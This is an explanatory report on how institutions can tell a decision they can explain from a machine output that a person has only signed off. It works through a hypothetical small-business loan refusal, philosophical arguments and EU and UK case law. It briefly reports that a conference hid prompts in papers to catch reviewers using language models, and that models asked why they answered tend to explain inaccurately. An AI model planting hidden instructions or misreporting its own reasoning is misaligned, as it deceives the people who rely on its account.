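# Telling a decision an institution can explain from a machine output it has only approved

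## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to approve an output

Banks, welfare offices, employers and hospitals use software to assess individual cases. The software produces a score, ranking, recommendation or draft, and in many of these organisations a member of staff has to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The confirmation leaves a record, usually a name and a time. Sometimes the record follows real deliberation and the organisation can say why it decided as it did, but sometimes nobody deliberated. Lawyers, auditors, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to tell these situations apart, but they use words such as "decision", "reason" and "explanation" in different senses, so it helps to define these words using a single case.

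### One application, two files

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a statistical model to score loan applications from small businesses from 0 to 1. Firms that resemble past borrowers who repaid score higher, and the software recommends refusing any application that scores below 0.50. A joinery workshop with four employees applies for £40,000. Its owner trades in her own name, so the decision concerns a person as well as a business. The application scores 0.31, and the software recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the recommendation, and the lender turns her down.

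Suppose the lender's file on the case, referred to here as the signature file, holds the officer's name, the time (14:06 on a Tuesday), the score and the words "recommendation confirmed".

Now suppose a fuller version, the reasons file, which holds the same name, time and score plus a page of notes. One customer accounts for most of the workshop's sales, and that customer's contract runs out in three months. The workshop's spare cash would cover the loan repayments one and a half times with the contract, but only half of them without it. The model had no data on customer contracts. The officer checked the figures that went into the model against the workshop's bank statements, found that one of two overdraft breaches was the bank's own mistake, and disregarded it. He telephoned the owner, who had no renewal yet. He ended his notes by recording that his answer would have been different with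 a signed renewal, even at a score of 0.31, or if the request had been for £15,000, which the workshop could repay with or without the contract.

The signature file does not prove that the officer was careless, since he may have done all of this without writing it down. We also can't conclude from the reasons file that he was careful, because anyone can write such a page after a complaint arrives, or have a language model do it. For this reason, *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) insists that an explanation be a record of the reasoning as it occurred, not a summary written later. An officer who writes before the complaint cannot fit his account to it, but he can still paste in a stock paragraph, so an auditor has to test separately whether the checks took place.

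### The terms

The *output* is what the system produces about a case, here the 0.31 and the recommendation to refuse. The *decision* is the settled answer the institution acts on, here the lender's refusal of the loan. *Approval* is the recorded act by which a person lets the output take effect, here the officer's at 14:06.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, uses "decision" more broadly. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guide to automated decision-making, applies the word to any conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. By that definition, a scoring system can make a decision by itself. The narrower usage assigns every decision to the lender, even one that no employee has seen, because the lender acts on the system's answer and is responsible for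 explaining it.

A reviewer gives *mere approval*, or rubber-stamps an output, when he would have approved the same output whatever the facts of the case. The officer did this if he would have confirmed a score of 0.31 even with the signed renewal on his desk. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the same risk in government offices, where caseworkers might approve a recommendation without reasoning about the case themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that volume makes the problem worse, and recommends that reviewers document a reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree. Many offices require a reason only for disagreement, which makes it easier to agree.

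An *operative reason* is one the decision actually depended on, so that without it the decision could have been different. In the reasons file, the expiring contract is an operative reason because a renewal would have reversed the decision. This definition is practical for institutions because they have no mind to examine, but an investigator can often find out what would have happened if one fact had been different.

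US credit law already relies on something close to this idea. When lenders refuse credit to consumers or businesses, they send notices covered by the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in a notice to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. Telling her only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. A CFPB sample notice for an applicant who missed that score gives as reasons too few bank references, type of occupation, too little credit experience and the number of recent credit inquiries. Such a notice still contains much less than the reasons file, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted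 against the applicant.

A *justification* shows that the decision was right or permissible, whatever led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which the agent does it. Its example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for a government to levy it, but the government's real motive may be that politicians in it have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. In the joinery case, suppose the score of 0.31 came from a clerical error that attached another firm's unpaid debts to the workshop, and the officer confirmed it without looking. A month later the big customer leaves, and the loan would have gone bad. The lender can now justify the refusal by pointing to the loss of that customer, but that had nothing to do with why it refused.

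Legal writers do not always separate explanation sharply from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, in which the decision-maker identifies the main factors that led to a decision and then adds why the decision was right and just. This account describes an honest court judgment well enough, but it fits less well when an institution builds a justification afterwards from facts that nobody weighed.

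An *institutional explanation* is an institution's own account of the operative reasons for a decision, which it can defend when questioned. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) takes explaining to mean communicating information that enables an audience to reach a justified understanding, not a mere feeling of understanding. A fluent letter that satisfies the workshop's owner but misstates why the lender refused her would fail that standard. *What goes into an explanation?*, older guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, asks for much the same where a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The organisation has to make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the help of the output.

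A *model explanation* is an account of how the system reached its output, produced by the system or by a tool applied to it. Such a tool might attribute most of the workshop's low score to its short trading history and its overdraft. That would explain the score of 0.31 but leave out the threshold of 0.50, which some manager chose, and whatever the officer was thinking when he confirmed. The CFPB makes a similar distinction for credit scores that lenders buy. Listing the key factors behind a consumer's credit score does not by itself give the specific reasons for the lender's refusal.

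The two kinds of account coincide when the score settles the matter. The CFPB commentary covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement, and it ties the stated reasons to the stage at which the application failed. If the application fails on the score alone, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If it passes and an officer then refuses it, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer refuses the application after his own assessment, the lender must draw on both. In the workshop's case, if the 0.31 settled the matter and the officer merely approved it, a letter citing the expiring contract would be false, however sensible it sounded. The lender therefore cannot write a truthful letter until it knows whether its officer really assessed the application.

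Even a diligent officer may lack the information he needs to explain a decision. Suppose the model's developers noted in their test report that scores are unreliable for firms with less than three years of accounts, but a manager left the note out of a two-page summary, and the officer saw only a score with two decimals. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss "qualification attrition". It creates what he calls a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds a sound commitment requires and those still available to the person who authorises it. This can happen even when each contributor works competently. Hill offers a theory without measurements, so how often it happens remains open, but the theory explains how an institution can hold the relevant knowledge and still be unable to explain its decision.

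### Approval without explanation, and explanation without approval

Two questions sort the cases. Did a person approve the output before it took effect? Can the institution state the operative reasons?

| | The institution can state the operative reasons | The institution cannot state them |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approved it** | The officer refuses the workshop because of the expiring contract, and the reasons file records what he checked. | The officer confirms the 0.31. The lender has the signature file, and nobody can add to it. |
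| **No person approved it** | The lender's written policy refuses every applicant who is currently bankrupt, and software applies the policy. | The software sends out refusals by itself, and nobody at the lender knows what drove the scores. |

The bankruptcy rule shows that a lender can explain a decision without anyone approving the output. No officer reviews the bankrupt applicant's case, yet the lender can tell him which fact counted, who adopted the rule, and that he would have gone on to an ordinary assessment without the bankruptcy. In the US, when a lender refuses credit because of an automatic-denial factor, the CFPB commentary requires it to disclose that specific factor. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The till accepts or rejects each card, but a human made the decision when choosing the rule.

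A lender can explain a rule perfectly even if the rule is bad, such as one that turns away people who went bankrupt because of a hospital bill. And the rule is easy to explain more because it is simple than because it was fixed in advance. The ICO contrasts the card example with a lettings platform whose system weighs an applicant's letting history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" before it allows or blocks a lease. People also wrote that software and fixed its workings beforehand, but the system evaluates each applicant, and an owner who pointed to the code would explain very little to a rejected applicant.

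The signature file shows that approval is not sufficient either. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which nothing happens until a person has exercised judgement, and it favours the stricter design where a single error does serious harm. The lender has partly adopted that design, since its software holds back every refusal until an officer confirms it. The officer can therefore stop an error, but his confirmation does not give the lender any reasons for the refusal, and if he confirms everything, his power to stop errors makes no difference to the applicants. Data-protection law has its own criteria for the related question of whether the human involvement was meaningful.

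### Who answers to whom

An explanation needs somebody entitled to ask for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone is not accountability, because an institution can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having to examine it.

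Inside the lender, the loan officer who reviews a case answers to management for what he looked at and why he agreed. Management answers to the board for the arrangement as a whole, including the choice of model, the threshold, the number of cases per officer and the time each one gets. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets out these roles in its Three Lines Model. Managers who run the lending own its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance monitor and challenge those managers but are still part of management. The board delegates the work, oversees it, and remains accountable to the lender's stakeholders for that oversight. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the controls work. They stay independent by taking no management decisions, because an auditor who approved loans last month could not credibly audit those approvals. This description follows an older text of the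 model, which the IIA replaced in July 2026 with a version in its *Statements of Position* written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survived the revision.

For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, boards that report under the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls, including operational ones, were effective at the balance sheet date. The Financial Reporting Council sets UK auditing standards, and according to its *Mythbuster* (2026), the external auditor's opinion does not cover this declaration. The auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything the auditor learned during the audit, but does not have to test the controls themselves. If a listed lender counts its officers'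 review of refusals among its material controls, its board may therefore declare that review effective without any outside auditor having tested it.

Regulators, who are outside the lender, can demand an account from it and impose penalties. The workshop's owner is also outside the lender but has much less power. She can ask for reasons and dispute them, but any consequences for the lender will usually have to come through someone else, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Bovens allows the consequences to come from somewhere other than the forum that asks the questions. Lazar holds that an explanation's adequacy depends on what its audience wants to do with it and is able to follow. The owner needs to know about the contract and the repayments, while an internal auditor needs the data that went into the model, the officer's notes and a few hundred other cases to compare with hers.

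When nobody at the lender can give the operative reasons, the auditor and the managers lose a way of finding errors. If another firm's debts have been entered in the workshop's record, they can't tell from the score of 0.31. The owner loses the means to contest the refusal. The ICO observes that people who know which data an organisation used can point out that some of it was wrong or missing, and that people who know the reasoning can build a coherent argument against it. Without that information, she can only say that she disagrees. It also becomes unclear who is responsible, because the officer can say that he followed the score, the manager that an officer checked it, and the supplier that its model only made a recommendation. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes Green, who argues that policies relying on human oversight create a loophole through which agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk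 accountability" for the harm.

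## Arguments about what an institution owes beyond a signature

If the lender kept only the signature file, the workshop's owner has a refusal and perhaps the name of an officer. One view is that the lender also owes her the reasons it actually acted on. Others hold that it would be enough to prove the score is reliable, or to have a competent person take responsibility for the refusal. Some lawyers and philosophers warn against asking more of a machine than anyone would get from a loan officer working alone.

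### The reasons that moved the institution

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, to improve its schools, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) takes up her question and argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

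The argument starts from an interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct to meet the rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions with power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm took personality tests for a series of low-skill service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the US employment regulator, but most applicants don't have a father with legal training and would not have known how to interpret the score.

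Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, adds that an opaque system can be reliable, fair and trusted and still fall short, because it hides from people what they could do to affect the outcome. The workshop's owner can chase the renewal or come back and ask for £15,000 if the lender tells her about the expiring contract, but not if it tells her only that she scored 0.31, even if that is a good estimate.

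Read strictly, this view requires the reasons the lender really acted on. Vredenburgh's requirement is slightly different. She asks for the rule, the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case, and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. She thinks people seldom need to know an official's private motives. An Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments took each claimant's annual income and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. A fruit picker who earned 13,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, and might receive a debt notice for weeks in which she had no income. Anyone who knows the method can see the flaw without knowing what any official was thinking. Lazar makes a similar point about human decision-makers, who can say what rationale they had before them, whether they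 treated like cases alike and whether the right people decided, without analysing anybody's private motivations.

However, a general rule explains the lender's refusal of the workshop only if a person or some software applied it. If neither did, a letter citing the rule would be as false as one citing a contract nobody looked at.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases. They think it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what people really want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), object that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. They argue that an explanation must be true and independently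 checkable to help people stand up for themselves, and that requiring this makes decisions less accurate in open-ended work, where the decision-maker discovers what matters along the way. An example might be an experienced lender who senses that something is off in a business plan. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation in particular settings.

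On cost, Vredenburgh argues that an institution may keep its complicated model and explain decisions through simpler, high-level rules, with free experts to help the people affected. This answers the objection about cost better than it answers Cordasco and Véliz, because a simple rule can be roughly true of a model and still wrong about a particular case. Even if unjustified refusals are rare, nobody knows in advance which ones they will be, so a lender that records no reasons until someone finds a mistake will have none for the mistaken cases. This is a stronger argument for a duty to be able to explain every refusal than for a duty to send everyone an explanation. The explanation also need not always go to the person affected. In Lazar's example, an army owes its enemies no account of its AI-assisted decisions but does owe one to the representatives of the civilians it protects.

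### A well-tested prediction as a reason

In a 2018 article for the RSA, a British charity, Leonard argues that a decision must be explainable, because those affected must be able to challenge it, but that a software prediction used in the explanation needs only to be justifiable. So-called automated decision systems, she says, only predict, and people then decide. She gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug has cured many people with similar conditions, so the doctor predicts that it will work here too. That is a good explanation, even if nobody fully understands how the drug works. At a minimum, Leonard suggests, a software system should be at least as accurate as a trained human, and no more accurate system should be readily available.

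The lender might write, "We refused your application because our model, which assesses applications better than our officers do, rated the risk as too high. Its test record is enclosed." If the score decided the application, that letter would be true. The owner could then argue that the prediction was irrelevant to her application or that the model was not accurate enough.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) sets out more demanding versions of this position before criticising them. The philosophers Durán and Jongsma count a system as reliable only if expert knowledge also supports the link between its inputs and its conclusions, so software that scored criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable, however well it did on a technical test. London argues that in medicine, preferring explainable but less accurate tools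 leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests. A demand for explanation that ignores these harms is hard to defend.

Buijsman's main objection is that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% without help, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Other people rely on a system too much. Either way, the lender cannot determine how good its refusals are by testing the model alone.

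General evidence also can't show whether the records in a single case are correct. A drug trial provides good evidence about patients like this one, but none about whether the clinic has mixed up two patients' notes. Leonard doubts that explanations help someone harmed by a rare error. In her example, a system wrongly rates a borrower as risky because he has no credit history, and even when he knows this, he can't prove that he would repay. But the information about that borrower is correct. If the workshop's record includes another firm's debts, the owner can prove the mistake in an afternoon once she hears about them.

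Someone who trusts validation can answer by changing what the system does. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software scores each claim and automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without the software's help and pay many of them. Accuracy justifies the automatic payments, which nobody wants to contest, and every refused claimant can talk to a person who has reasons. In another of his examples, software suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about a patient who may have sepsis, and the clinicians use the test results to explain their diagnosis. The insurer's employees are not fully independent of the software, since anyone who receives a claim can infer that it scored badly. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system produces better final results, anyone who cares only about results has no objection to it.

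### Motivating and normative reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further than Leonard. They argue that a right to a justification, rather than to an explanation, is what matters to people subject to automated decisions.

They rely on the difference between the motivating reasons that explain an act and the normative reasons that justify it. In one of their examples, a man called John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He can't be bothered to see his doctor, so he gives blood, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and notify him. His wish to find out explains what he did but does not justify it, since his doctor could have told him without any risk to other patients. Appeal courts assess normative reasons. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor,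 is sympathetic to the police.

Their case against tools that generate model explanations rests on this distinction. One well-known tool, LIME, builds a simple linear formula that gives the same answer as the complicated model for a single refused applicant, say Steve. Steve may then hear that a higher income would have got him the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, the tool would build a different formula, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but not follow it everywhere. Babic and colleagues conclude that such tools don't give the motivating reasons they are meant to give. They also find no good normative reasons in the results, because fitting a line to a model involves no moral judgement.

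For Babic and colleagues, a justification is an acceptable ethical case for the way a system distributes expected benefits and harms. They imagine software ranking a hundred people who are waiting for kidneys. The fifty white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, the fifty Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the software puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. A list of the factors behind his position would not settle whether it is acceptable. People have to argue about need, survival and equal treatment, and perhaps about whether a neutral procedure such as a coin toss could excuse the result. Babic and colleagues leave open how much weight to give the process and how much to give the outcome. They would not expect a justification for each prediction in high-speed share trading, but they think a patient may have a claim to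 one when scarce medical care is at stake. They conclude that if a model is reliable and justifiable, "it can be trusted even if it cannot be explained".

This works better for the design of a queue than for the workshop's refusal. In the version where a clerk attached another firm's debts to the workshop and the big customer later left, the lender now has a sound normative reason for the refusal, and its model may be reliable and fair on the whole. But it would refuse the owner again next year because of the same false record, even if her order book were full. To get the record corrected, she needs the operative reason, which is close to what Babic and colleagues call a "causal reason". They accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, and another firm's debts also undermine a decision, though through a mistake rather than corruption. The comparison with appeals also assumes that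 someone has already given reasons, as they partly acknowledge, but the signature file contains none.

They might reply that the lender should now check whether the refusal still stands given the true facts. Often it should, but it is then making a second decision, which it should date as new instead of passing off the new reasons as the old ones.

### A person who takes responsibility

A structural engineer signs drawings that junior colleagues and software produced, and a minister answers for letters she never read. Nobody expects either of them to reconstruct how each line was produced. On the ownership view, it is enough that a competent person with the authority to decide accepts responsibility. The workshop's owner then knows whom to approach, and an officer who must answer for a bad refusal has a reason to check it before he signs. Someone can also take responsibility for a decision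 when nobody can recover its causes.

An institution can make an officer responsible for a decision without giving him control over it. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. If the officer has forty seconds per case and can't see the data behind the score, the institution gains somebody to blame and little else. People can also blame the machine. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people blame agents for the reasons on which they acted, so a system that gives reasons for its outputs may itself seem blameworthy and can serve as a scapegoat. In both cases, the managers who chose the threshold and the workload may escape attention.

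Ye (2026) proposes a more demanding kind of ownership in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a workshop position paper without an experiment. The reviewer must understand the judgement, endorse it and be able to defend it. Ye's main example is academic peer review. A reviewer may adopt a criticism that a language model wrote if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. If she submits objections she cannot evaluate, the judgement is "unowned", even if the objections are right.

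Ye thinks institutions spend too much effort on finding out whether people used AI. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who might have broken a ban on language models, then rejected hundreds of submissions. This revealed little about which parts of a review someone had delegated, or whether the reviewer could have defended them. Ye wants institutions to identify the judgements that matter most. For each one, a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting it. Institutions would not need a complete log of prompts and revisions.

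People must also be able to say honestly how they worked. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might take it for laziness. Loan officers would probably do the same. If colleagues think less of an officer for admitting that he relied on the score, he will stop mentioning it in his notes, and the lender will no longer know what decides its cases.

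The ability to defend a judgement is the easiest of Ye's three conditions to check and the easiest to fake. An officer who has never opened the workshop's file can read it on the morning of the complaint hearing, find the contract and argue the case well. He has then produced a normative reason, but whether he owned the judgement at 14:06 depends on what he understood and endorsed at that time. Ye offers no test for this.

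### The same standard for people and machines

The officer may not know why he refused the loan, even if he is honest. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's blog post, asks whether a loan officer knows every factor behind her decision and how much each one counted, including whether her view of the economy played a part and exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. When a law firm hires a student, the interviewers may each give a different account, and the firm can't say how much weight it gave the candidate's Arabic or body language. But it can say what information it considered, who took part, and that her intellect and record clearly exceeded its standard. Debevoise argues that most uses of generative AI can already meet the standard expected of people.

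In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Experiments in which people sincerely give reasons for choices they never made add to this evidence.

Debevoise imagines a CV-scoring tool that could name the two factors that weighed most heavily in a score, and asks whether that explanation is any worse than what a human scorer could offer. But Debevoise also says in the same post that a language model asked why it gave an answer will almost certainly reply inaccurately. A firm would therefore have to show that its own tool can name the right two factors before claiming that the tool explains scores as well as a person could.

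Some philosophers of mind add that giving a reason also commits a person to acting consistently with it. If an officer says he refused the workshop because of an expiring contract, his colleagues will object if he ignores an expiring contract the next day. Even if his statement poorly described what went on in his head, it may become a fair guide to what he does next. Lazar's point also matters here. A lender has files, colleagues and an appeals process, so its explanations need not rest on one officer's introspection. The fair comparison is between the whole arrangement with the machine and the whole arrangement without it.

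Defenders of parity have a strong reply, which is that machines are easier to test than people. The lender can put the workshop's application through its model again with one fact changed, and can repeat the test a hundred times if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same input. An officer asked to decide again would remember the first application. Equal treatment would then mean asking, for both the officer and the model, whether the decision would have been different without the stated reason.

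### The line between approval and decision, in X, M and D

That question lets us state the distinction more exactly. In this report's own formulation, let X be the facts of the case, M the machine output and D the decision.

- **Mere approval:** D does not depend on X once M is fixed. For the same output m and any two sets of facts x and x′, D(x, m) = D(x′, m).
- **Explained decision:** D has stated reasons whose alteration would alter D.

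In the reasons file, the officer refuses the loan at a score of 0.31 if the contract is expiring, but lends at the same score if the owner has a signed renewal. His decision depends on the contract even when the score is fixed, so he did more than approve the machine's output. The contract is also the reason he gave for his decision.

The facts (X) can affect the decision directly or through the output (M), which the system computes from part of X. The test for mere approval holds M fixed, so only the direct route remains open. The test for an explained decision leaves both routes open. If the lender says that the overdraft caused the refusal, testing that explanation means changing the overdraft, letting the model produce a new score and checking whether the lender would still refuse. A decision can therefore be explained even if the officer merely approved the output, because the lender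 can still give a true account of what led to the refusal.

Sometimes a decision has two sufficient reasons. A loan applicant may be bankrupt and also about to lose her only customer, and the lender would refuse her for either fact alone. The lender should then state both. Two reasons meet this test if removing both would change the decision and each would have been enough without the other.

*A board adopts a rule in advance.* The lender's software recommends refusal for everyone who is currently bankrupt, and nobody looks at anything else. Once the recommendation M is fixed, no other fact changes the decision D, so an officer who signs these refusals gives mere approval. The lender can still explain every refusal, because the bankruptcy affects D through M. The judgement took place when the board adopted the rule, and the same test applies there. If the board would have accepted the supplier's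 default setting whatever the evidence on bankrupt borrowers, it too gave mere approval.

*A reviewer overrides at random.* Suppose an officer rejects every output for which a ten-sided die lands on 1. His decisions vary for the same M, so the equation above fails even though he hasn't looked at anything. The definition has to cover probabilities as well: P(D | X, M) = P(D | M), meaning that for a given output, the probability of each decision is the same whatever the facts. By that definition, his approvals are still mere approvals. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, he will on average reject 100, of which 5 are wrong and 95 are right. A manager who looks only at how often officers disagree with the software will think the officer is doing well.

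*A reviewer studies the output and nothing else.* A language model drafts a four-page memo on the workshop. The officer spends an hour reading it and questioning its logic, but never opens the bank statements. He could catch a contradiction in the memo, but not an invented figure. Despite his effort, the formulation counts this as mere approval, because he would decide the same way on the same memo whatever the bank statements showed.

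If an institution claims to have judged a case on its merits, its decision must depend on the facts. If changes in X would leave D the same by either route, no fact the lender cites can have been an operative reason. A lottery for scarce vaccine is different, because the true reason for each outcome is the draw. But dependence on the facts is not sufficient. Suppose an officer lends at 0.31 to people from his old school and refuses everyone else. His decisions depend on X with M fixed, so he is not just approving the machine's output. But his letters cite cash flow, which has no effect on his decisions, so they don't explain his refusals. If he named the school instead, the refusals would be explained but still indefensible, so a lender needs normative reasons as well as operative ones.

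*A reviewer rightly agrees with a perfect model.* Two officers each confirm 1,000 outputs out of 1,000, and every output is correct. Anna checks each file against the evidence and finds nothing wrong. Ben signs without looking. If someone had attached the workshop's 0.31 to a thriving firm, Anna would have stopped it and Ben would have let it through, so only Ben is merely approving outputs. Their past decisions don't reveal this difference, because they would have decided differently only in cases that never arose. Ben may reasonably argue that the model's test record makes checking a waste of time. If so, the lender should say that it decided to trust the model, and stop telling applicants that an officer reviewed their case. To find out which officers work like Anna, the lender has to see what they do with a wrong output, either one that has already occurred or one that an auditor plants.

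## How courts and regulators judge whether a person really decided

Courts and regulators work from files, job descriptions and whatever the institution tells them, often years after the event. They rarely see how a reviewer handles a planted error. They ask whether a person made the decision at all, and what explanation the institution must give. In European law, the second question often depends on the first, because some rights to an explanation exist only where no person really decided.

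### When a score is already a decision

In 1978 France barred its courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The European Union (EU) generalised the idea in 1995, and it now appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the outcome.

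Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human signature were enough to avoid it, a lender could exempt all its refusals by paying someone to confirm them. The EU's data-protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token.

A German case raised a further difficulty, because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. The borrower, called OQ in the court papers, asked the credit agency SCHUFA what it held about her and wanted it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business customers took the decisions. The Wiesbaden court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the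 score because it had not taken the decision, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, so it could not explain it either.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law validly permits such scoring.

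In this report's terms, the score is still an output and the refusal is still the bank's decision. The CJEU classed the scoring itself as a "decision" in law so that the company that understood the score would have to account for it. The court's test, whether the lender draws strongly on the score, is also easier to meet than the test for mere approval. Suppose the workshop's lender buys its scores from an agency, and its officers follow them in 96 cases out of 100 but examine the other four carefully and depart from the score. The officers aren't approving everything blindly, yet the lender probably still draws strongly on the scores. The CJEU put no number on "strongly", but the Wiesbaden court had described a score that normally determines whether the customer gets a contract, and on what terms.

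### Reviewers who made no difference

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what particular reviewers had done, which the CJEU did not have to do in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Four drivers had challenged Uber over the deactivation of their accounts. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. The court found these reviews to be only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court could point to no case in which the team had talked to a driver after the first warning and temporary block, before deciding whether to deactivate him permanently.

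A conversation with the person affected can give the reviewer facts that the software doesn't have. A driver might explain that a closed road caused the detour that looked like fraud. If nobody asks, the reviewer can check the software's evidence but is unlikely to find out what is missing from it.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown this. The published summaries also disagree, as WageIndicator ends by reporting that the deactivations were not based solely on automated processing. That is hard to reconcile with the finding about symbolic review, and it makes the judgment a weaker guide than its best-known phrase suggests. Even so, Uber had to show what its reviewers did and could not win the argument just by saying that they existed.

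In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different complaint, which 171 French drivers had made about events between 2018 and 2022. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The authority found that Uber had suspended drivers automatically on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" as the ground for the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for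 unlawful automated decision-making*.

Because the authority found no human intervention, it did not need to say how much would have been enough. The fine therefore gives little guidance to a lender whose officers open some files.

Neither case shows how common empty review is. A judgment shows where a court drew the line on the facts before it, and those facts reached the court because somebody complained and could pursue the case. Counting judgments would therefore mostly measure who had help. The French drivers had a human-rights association to bring their complaint and a digital-rights group to help them obtain data. The workshop's owner has a letter with an officer's name on it, and nothing in the letter would make her suspect that he never read her file.

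### The British criteria

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Institutions may now automate most significant decisions, although stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

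These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If the lender wrongly counts its officer's glance at 14:06 as meaningful involvement, it will conclude that it owes the workshop's owner none of them. She then loses the human review that might have corrected the mistake, and she has no easy way to find out that it was made.

Parliament did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The Secretary of State can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a future minister could make the test much easier or much harder to pass without a new Act.

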